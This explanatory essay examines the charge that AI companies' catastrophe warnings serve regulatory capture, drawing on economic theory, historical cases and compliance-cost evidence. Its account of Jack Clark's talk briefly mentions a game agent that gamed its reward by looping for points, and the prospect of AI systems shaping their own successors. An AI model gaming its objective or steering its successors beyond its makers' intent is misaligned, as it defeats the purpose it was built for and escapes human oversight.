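# AI catastrophe warnings and regulatory capture: the arguments and the evidence

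## The accusation and the separate claims inside it

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the officials who enforce them, come to serve the industry they govern rather than the public. In AI policy, the term usually comes with the accusation that when the companies building the most capable systems warn of catastrophe, such as AI-assisted biological attack or loss of human control, the warnings help them obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Some investors, politicians and AI researchers make this accusation. Others answer that the dangers justify rules no matter who warns of them, and that companies put more effort into weakening regulation than into tightening it.

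### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, co-founder and policy head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a talk he had given in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). He compared the public to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, the light falls on "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

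Clark explained his fear with an example from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published a video of an AI agent playing a boat-racing game. Training had rewarded the agent for its score, so instead of finishing the race it circled the course indefinitely, hitting the same high-score barrel and setting itself on fire. Clark thinks a language model trained on a rough stand-in for "be helpful" poses the same problem. He added that AI systems had begun to contribute real portions of the code used to build their successors, and that he could not rule out a future system having its own ideas about how its successor should turn out. He called himself "deeply afraid", but also an optimist about making the technology work.

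The essay's policy proposals are milder than its imagery. Clark urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to mental health and to children, and publish details about misaligned systems (systems whose goals diverge from what their makers want). He did not name a bill or ask for licensing. A suspicious reader could still point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

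David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

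Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, and he compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that openness now might spare AI the restrictive reaction that nuclear power faced. On 21 October, Amodei published a long post disputing "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

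In that post Amodei wrote that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can want many startups to build products on its model and few to train competing models. His other point bears more directly on those competitors. California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic had supported, by his account exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of that exemption.

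By then Sacks had changed his accusation. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, had defended Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) described the episode as part of a growing divide in Silicon Valley. Sacks replied to Hoffman that the real issue was an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A company that pushes a political ideology through state law may be doing something objectionable, but it is not thereby protecting its market share.

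### What was at stake, and who writes the rules

Senate Bill 53 was two weeks old when the exchange began. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report problems. The Decoder noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

The California law was part of a larger fight over state regulation of AI. Earlier in 2025 the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025), arguing against fifty different rules in fifty states. Amodei called the proposal "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. In his October post he complained that it would have blocked state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. The Senate voted 99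 to 1 to strike out the moratorium. Sacks was therefore accusing a company that had opposed his administration on this question and, like nearly the whole Senate, had been on the winning side.

Congress, the White House and the states all make AI rules in the United States. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption, but it had not done so for AI by the end of November 2026. The White House cannot legislate, but it can direct federal agencies and put pressure on states. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers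 these moves and the objection that a president has no power to erase a state's law.

States, meanwhile, keep legislating, though not always successfully. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it considered one Republican's AI safety bill "unfixable", and the bill failed after clearing a House committee without dissent, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

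The case for a single national rule is partly about small firms. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that inconsistent state requirements are especially hard on smaller businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of overriding them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) records both positions. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, so that it would override only the weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 under a Republican president, and nobody can predict with much confidence what will pass.

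In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt them. They adopted the AI Act in 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, so the US concern about fifty different state rulebooks hardly arises in the same form.

### Which models the rules reach

Most of these laws single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service or a licensed partner's. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the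 model. The developer can't then recall it, which is one reason a rule written for closed models can be difficult or impossible for an open-weight developer to follow.

Lawmakers need some way to say which models count. A common device is the compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A rough rule for today's language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

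where tokens are the word-fragments of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to about 10^26 operations. Both the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act use 10^26. The European AI Act sets its line ten times lower, at 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, which makes it convenient in law, but it measures the effort that went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do. The Utah bill added a second test and reserved its heaviest duties for developers that earn at least $500 million a year.

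Where lawmakers set the threshold for a safety rule matters a good deal to the capture charge. A high threshold may exempt startups entirely, but with a low threshold, or none, the same rule may put a startup out of business.

### Four claims

Sacks's two sentences contain at least four claims, which people who quote them tend to accept or reject together. Holding Anthropic responsible for a "regulatory frenzy" is a claim of influence, that warnings change policy. Saying that the frenzy damages startups is a claim of effect, that the resulting rules favour large developers. Calling the companies' conduct a "strategy" is a claim of intent, that they seek that result. Calling their warnings "fear-mongering" is a claim of exaggeration, that the risks are overstated.

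Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose that a company's biologists test a new model and correctly find that it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. They tell a legislature, without exaggerating or thinking about their competitors. The legislature then requires every developer to buy an outside audit each year at a cost of $5 million. A company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.05% of its revenue, while a startup with revenue of $10 million pays half. In this invented example, the claims about influence and effect are true because the warning led to a rule that protects the large firm, but the claims about intent and exaggeration are false because the warning was sincere and accurate.

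Suppose an executive exaggerates a risk to win a licensing scheme that would keep newcomers out. Alarmed legislators adopt the scheme but exempt every company below a high revenue threshold. The claims about intent, influence and exaggeration are all true in this case, but the scheme doesn't harm the newcomers.

The remedy depends on which claim is true. If the only problem is the rule's effect, the rule can be redrafted and the warning still stands. If the danger is exaggerated, a fairer threshold will not help much, because the rule may have no good reason to exist. Many bad arguments on this subject move from "this rule would suit the company" to "the company wants it for that reason" to "so the danger isn't real" without the further evidence each step needs.

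Sacks himself accepts that some worry about AI is legitimate. On a podcast in May 2025, he called superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", and then said that the concerns were "being hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026), a Freedom Bunker piece wholly on his side, quotes both remarks. His claim of exaggeration is therefore about degree, and testing it would require an estimate of how much concern is justified.

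The capture charge doesn't require that warnings be insincere. An executive can believe a warning and also see that one draft of a bill would hurt a competitor. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took Sacks's core claim to be the stronger one that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic", and called this claim convenient for those who want AI to move faster. According to 404 Media, many of the industry's critics say that frightening talk makes a company's product seem more powerful and so more valuable. That would be a self-serving motive even if no legislation passed.

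### The camps

The closed frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most obvious interest in rules that burden newcomers. They also have an interest in having few rules, since rules would apply to them first. They do not act as a bloc, as their different responses to Senate Bill 53 showed.

Open-weight developers and their investors fear that safety rules will make it illegal or too risky to publish weights. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued in print that AI is "a moral obligation" rather than a risk to fear. This camp suspects that closed developers want open models banned. Deccan Chronicle reported in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* that Amodei denies this of Anthropic, though he wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models.

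Safety advocates think catastrophe is likely enough to justify binding rules, and some want development to pause. Outsiders often group them with the developers who issue similar warnings, but many safety advocates regard those developers as the problem.

Critics concerned with present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud, mostly want regulation too, but they worry that talk of extinction draws lawmakers' attention away from people AI is hurting now. EPIC, the privacy group, works largely in this area. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* overlaps with this camp but doesn't quite belong to it. It argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policy.

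Free-market critics distrust the regulator more than the technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* grants that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" but objects to fear appeals that push policymakers towards extreme measures. A conservative column, The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), cites aviation as a precedent, where the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier in forty years. Sacks's argument places him in this group, but he too has money in the outcome, as an investor and partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded (The Straits Times, *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, 2026). He left the adviser's post in March 2026 and has continued to make the charge, most recently over Amodei's proposals to slow the pace of AI development. Amodei replied in Fortune (2026) that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation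 as slowing technology down.

People in different parties suspect capture, and they draw different policy conclusions from it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argued from the left that President Trump is a fool to think regulation is unnecessary, and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

The camps mixed most strikingly in November 2026, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, when signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors while it "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building it faster. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement. The Center rejects the exaggeration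 claim but makes a version of the intent claim. Sacks blames Anthropic for too much state regulation, whereas the Center alleges that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026).

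## What regulatory capture means and how it can be shown

Scholars have used "capture" for both Sacks's complaint and the Center for AI Safety's. Sacks has in mind the older meaning, which goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but later writers associated it with him.

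### What a firm can gain from a rule

Stigler argued that an industry can profit from the state's power to coerce through a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like margarine suppressed), or legally enforced price-fixing. He thought an industry would usually prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if existing refiners had not had to split it with every new one.

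Stigler thought an informed public would vote such a quota down. But nobody can hold a referendum on every quota, so elected representatives decide. A few firms with a lot at stake have more reason to lobby them than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

He tested the idea on state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States set looser limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks took less of the railroads' business because the average rail haul was longer. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This correlation suggests that the railroads' interests mattered, but it doesn't show what the railroads did. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence, because both states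 allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

Stigler's theory does not explain how large AI developers could use rules against startups already in business, as they are accused of doing. In his theory, regulation protects an industry from outsiders, but politics also gives the small firms inside it more influence than the market would. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%.

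*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm may gain immediately by making its rivals' production more expensive, because the rivals then produce less and the market price rises. The rivals don't have to go out of business for this to work. A firm that instead tries to ruin its rivals by undercutting them loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

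The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. Suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) by ΔMC and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. If the dominant firm keeps its output where it was, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs)],

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price goes up, and εs measures how sharply the fringe expands. The dominant firm profits from the rule if Δp is larger than ΔAC. Take a market share of 60%, ε of 1 and εs of 2, all invented. A rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the price by about $4.44, and the dominant firm comes out ahead if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers can easily do without the product, it gains much less.

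Much of the cost of an AI safety rule may be fixed. A yearly audit, for example, costs the same however many customers a developer serves, so it doesn't change marginal cost. It can still help a large developer, but only by driving small ones out or discouraging new ones from starting, an effect that Salop and Scheffman's framework also allows for. The model identifies the conditions under which a firm would profit from a rule, but establishing whether any firm asked for the rule requires historical evidence.

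### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew quite a bit, and that people in the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some feared he would get rid of the rules.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could satisfy both groups with one law and defend it on the Baptists' moral grounds.

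Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care most about a rule's details. For example, they want a Sunday ban to cover legal sales but not drinking itself, which Baptists might also want to ban. Yandle therefore told readers to look for clauses that exempt existing plants or require a particular technology instead of a result. His favourite case was the 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power stations to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated. Miners of cleaner western coal did not, and Yandle thought some people who simply wanted clean air had no reason to either.

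In his account, the two groups need not conspire or even speak to each other. They can also be hard to tell apart. When Congress threatened the subsidy for corn-based ethanol in 1998, the corn growers' association celebrated Earth Day and promoted ethanol as a remedy for global warming. An AI executive who warns of catastrophe could likewise be a Baptist, a bootlegger, or both.

### Capture through information and outlook

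Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the theories that followed Stigler, focusing mainly on utilities. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* takes from Dal Bó a broad definition of capture, in which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Some models in his review have three tiers, with the legislature at the top, an agency in the middle and the firm at the bottom. The firm knows its own costs, the agency can discover some of them, and the legislature depends on what the agency reports. The firm gains if the agency keeps quiet about what it finds, so it might offer a regulator a well-paid job later or threaten the agency with a damaging fight. It can also sway an honest agency by choosing which facts to supply.

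ProMarket, the Stigler Center's publication, lists control over the information that policymakers receive as a separate mechanism, "epistemological capture". The legal scholar James Kwak describes a stronger form, "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's view of the world so fully that they think they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda.

These ideas are plausible but very hard to test. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter, 2014) summarises work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that shows why. In a complex field, regulators need specialist information that only companies have, so their decisions may appear to favour industry even when the regulators are trying to serve the public. The result can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than most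 officials do, so an official who relies on them is not necessarily captured.

### The standard of proof

Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that any regulation redistributes income, so someone always gains. A researcher who assumes the winner captured the regulator will therefore find capture every time.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require much more. They define capture as an industry repeatedly pushing regulation, by its own intent and action, away from the public interest and towards its own. They say anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively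 enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 as an example of evidence that falls short of this. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter records only what one interested observer expected to happen, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

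This standard requires three of the four claims in Sacks's post: influence, effect and intent. The fourth, exaggeration, matters indirectly, because whether a law serves the public interest depends partly on how dangerous AI is. People can therefore agree on every fact about the lobbying and still disagree about whether it was capture. Someone who thinks AI could plausibly kill millions of people will see a strict licensing law as a service to the public, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see it as a favour to whoever gets the licences.

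Companies seldom write down that they want to hurt the public, so this standard will leave some real capture unproven. Carpenter and Moss admit this but accept it because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

Stigler described entry-barrier capture, in which firms obtain rules that keep competitors away. Much of Carpenter and Moss's argument concerns a kind he left out, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, delayed, left unenforced or removed. Federal pre-emption of state law can serve this purpose. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and Carpenter and Moss class this among the tools of deregulation. Pre-empting state AI laws is not always corrosive, since a national rule can be better than the state rules it replaces.

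Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. Health, safety and environmental rules now apply across many industries, and companies unite more easily behind lower costs than behind a barrier that would hurt some of them. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts that this change has happened but thinks the word "capture" no longer fits, because a firm that wants a rule removed doesn't want to control the regulator. The choice of word doesn't matter as long as readers know whether an accuser means pressure to expand regulation or pressure to reduce it.

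Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if a rule's benefit to the public still exceeds its ordinary cost plus the loss that capture adds, and strong if the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace it completely. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. People who allege capture often go on to demand repeal, which would leave the public worse off if the capture is weak.

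### Three cases

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 controlled US airline routes and fares and kept out new major long-distance airlines, comes closest to a proven case of capture. The harm could be measured by comparison with airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which were outside the Board's control and charged much lower fares for comparable distances.

The evidence of intent is weaker. At Senate hearings in 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the businesses they regulated, but he was a critic speaking about agencies in general. The airlines had lobbied for the 1938 law, and most of them opposed deregulation in the 1970s, so they clearly valued the system. But the law also required the Board to promote the growth of aviation, and its members may have thought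 that shielding the existing carriers did so. To settle the matter, a historian would have to show that airline pressure caused the refusals. Carpenter and Moss think this proof "remains elusive" even in this case.

Federal meat inspection is a more mixed case. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, President Theodore Roosevelt's investigators confirmed much of this, and Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in June. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest packers had welcomed federal inspection, though many people remember the law as a victory of reformers over the industry. European governments had restricted American meat over fears of disease, so an official stamp would help exports, and the cost of inspection would fall hardest on small competitors.

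The changes Congress made to the bill support only part of this. Senator Albert Beveridge's version charged packers a fee for inspection and required a date on canned meat. The packers fought both provisions, and their allies in the House of Representatives removed them, leaving the Treasury to pay for inspection. The industry acted openly and won a law that was weaker and cheaper for it. Public funding is not obviously against the public interest, but dropping the date requirement is harder to defend and looks like corrosive capture.

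There is less evidence that the act created a barrier to entry. Public funding of inspection spared small packers the fee too. The act also covered only meat that crossed state lines or went abroad, so many small local slaughterers escaped federal inspection. Kolko's evidence that the big packers wanted inspection therefore doesn't establish that the rule kept rivals out. Inspection could also protect the public even if the packers liked it, because shoppers can't see disease in a can of beef, so if this was capture, it was probably weak.

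An industry can support a rule and benefit from it without having captured the regulator. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which limited the room for new stations. Later writers called the decision a classic case of capture because existing broadcasters gained from it. Moss and Carpenter report that when Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record, they found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, from listeners to equipment manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. The broadcasters had a motive and they benefited, but the charge of capture failed because the study did not find that they had pushed the commission away from the public interest.

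### Andreessen's bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, applied Yandle's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were also bootleggers because their universities, think tanks or activist groups paid them to attack AI. He argued that the bootleggers tend to win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

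His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks then grew bigger. The economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, gives this some support. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that Dodd-Frank's costs led many smaller banks to exit, and that large drug companies likewise bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small ones.

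Peltzman was describing the effects of rules that may do good on balance. The largest banks spent heavily lobbying against parts of Dodd-Frank. If the law still helped them against smaller banks, Andreessen has an example of a harmful side effect, but he would need more evidence to call it capture.

The larger difficulty is that a bootlegger's profit is not evidence about whether the Baptist is right. In one of Yandle's own examples, the US government stopped logging on more than five million acres of federal forest in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared, and its first-quarter profit in 1992 rose 81% to $86.6 million. Establishing whether the owl was in danger would still take surveys of the owl population.

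Andreessen also argued against the Baptists directly. He wrote that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own, and that predictions of catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. Whether these arguments are right does not depend on whether bootleggers profit from the Baptists' campaign.

His use of Yandle works better as a warning to the Baptists, who in this case are the people who fear AI catastrophe. They could get a law that costs small developers a great deal and makes nobody safer, much as some environmentalists celebrated scrubbers on plants that burned low-sulfur coal. They have good reason to read closely any bill that a large AI company supports, and to ask whether a less burdensome version would protect people equally well.

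### When the accusation itself serves an industry

Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and stands to gain if they face few rules. Yandle's scheme also allows for bootleggers who oppose regulation, and some people in the AI debate call their tactic "reverse regulatory capture". A company or investor that wants no rules says that powerful companies are behind a proposed rule. People who distrust powerful companies then oppose it. If the rule fails, none of the developers it would have covered has to follow it, including the powerful companies those people distrust.

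This can happen even when the person making the accusation is sincere. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a scholarly case for legislating less about new technology, partly because companies such as Google and Facebook would probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely on general law about fraud, injury and contract, which judges adapt case by case. This deserves to be taken seriously because, as Yandle points out, judges are somewhat unpredictable, and some shut polluters down under the common law. However, companies organised enough to shape a statute can also block one. Courts also mostly award damages after the harm, which is little use against the catastrophes that AI safety bills are meant to prevent.

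Carpenter and Moss noticed the same habit well before the AI debate. They wrote that casual claims of capture often come with a demand to abandon a policy rather than reform it, and they suspected that some of the fatalism about preventing capture was strategic. Moral arguments can also be used against regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's account of working in government under several administrations, found that the winning "Baptist", or moral, arguments vary greatly from one administration to another. Under a president who dislikes regulation, defending startups against giant companies can be a Baptist argument, and investors can pay to spread it.

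Reverse capture needs evidence just as the original charge does. To show it, one would have to establish that the rule would have served the public, that an industry campaign helped to defeat or weaken it, and that the companies behind the campaign were trying to escape regulation. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard of proof to firms that try to shape the intellectual climate as to firms that lobby for a barrier to entry. An investor in startups may also be right that a particular bill would crush them, and one can check by reading the bill and working out what compliance would cost.

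## Whether safety rules favour large developers

Safety rules can favour large developers even if nobody meant them to. The argument is that the rules carry fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's income, and that the officials who draft them rely on large developers to tell them what is feasible. Those developers will tend to describe whatever they already do. If all these premises hold, safety rules should entrench the leading companies.

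The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has published one of the fuller versions of this argument. It argues that large companies can steer lawmakers towards legal categories that shift compliance costs onto other firms. These companies are already politically organised, whereas the people who might found a competitor in five years have no lobbyist. R Street accepts that many safety campaigners are sincere, but thinks the danger of capture exists "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks".

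Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation "to unjustly enrich themselves". He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold much of the power. He describes the injustices that captured safety rules could do to small developers and the public, criticises existing proposals for preventing them, and presents all this as a reason for caution.

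The premise about expertise has good support. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the industry's influence on American discussions of general-purpose AI as extensive. But officials who depend on large developers for information might just as easily write rules that are too weak, which would suit small developers too. The argument that safety rules entrench large developers therefore depends mostly on costs.

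### What compliance costs

At the same invented compliance cost of $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.01% of it, a company with $500 million would pay 1%, and a company with $50 million would pay 10%. Anthropic would pay even less than 0.01%, because its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

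Few estimates exist for actual AI laws, and most concern a different kind of rule. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average "high-risk" system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the Commission, put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, with upkeep of about €71,400 a year. A company with €2 million in revenue could spend up to a sixth of its annual revenue on the set-up alone. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, so many of the companies that make them are small.

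There is even less evidence on the cost of complying with frontier safety laws. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several chatbots how many hours a company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers for the first year ranged from about 1,000 to nearly 3,000 hours, or roughly $200,000 to $600,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and an outside audit would add to the cost. Still, the guesses suggest that $5 million may be too high for a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents.

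The cost of compliance can also be compared with the cost of building a frontier model. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the true cost of a model is a good deal higher.

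A $5 million compliance bill adds less than 4% to the cost of a $140 million training run at 10^26 operations, but more than a third to the cost of a $14 million run at 10^25. Salop and Scheffman's framework implies that a fixed cost helps a large company only if it drives a rival out or keeps one from starting. A start-up that has raised enough money for the larger run will rarely give up over another $5 million, but one that has barely raised enough for the smaller run might.

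Amodei makes a related argument in his own defence, that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulation because better models need more computing power. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but chips are a much higher barrier than paperwork at the frontier, which supports his argument there.

Safety rules can also delay releases. Sacks, quoted by Kahn, objects that a federal agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A start-up with enough cash for eighteen months would spend a sixth of that time in a three-month queue, while a large developer could keep selling its existing models. This is a good objection to compulsory approval before release, but it has little force against a law that requires a company to publish a safety plan and lets it release the model the same day.

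Kahn replies to Sacks that regulated industries often stay competitive. Big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. Rules that are easier for large companies to follow therefore needn't destroy competition. But AI could turn out differently, since training a frontier model takes far more money than opening a restaurant, and a city can support thousands of restaurants.

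### Evidence from European privacy law

The best evidence on how a major new technology rule affects small firms comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, before and after enforcement of the EU's GDPR began. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration among vendors, measured by the sum of squared market shares, rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal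 data, particularly Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels, except among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. People who cite the 17% figure against AI rules should mention this reversal, but the exception suggests that the effect lasts where companies expect enforcement.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a more lasting effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how people choose apps, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers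 by about a third in the long run.

The new apps that were never released probably matter more than the existing ones that left the store. Many apps in the store had hardly any users, so few people would notice their loss. But nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so when half as many appear, some of the missing ones would have been hits. The study did not try to measure the gains in privacy, so its results don't show whether the law was worth having.

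These studies show that a costly rule can shrink a market and help its largest firms, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI than critics tend to assume. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including a single programmer with a flashlight app, and its exemptions for small firms are narrow, but most frontier safety laws are aimed at a handful of companies. The mechanism in the vendor study is also specific to data law. A website could be liable for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so it had a reason to drop the ones it didn't know. A company that buys access to a small developer's chatbot doesn't take on a comparable risk under a law that only requires the largest developers to publish safety plans.

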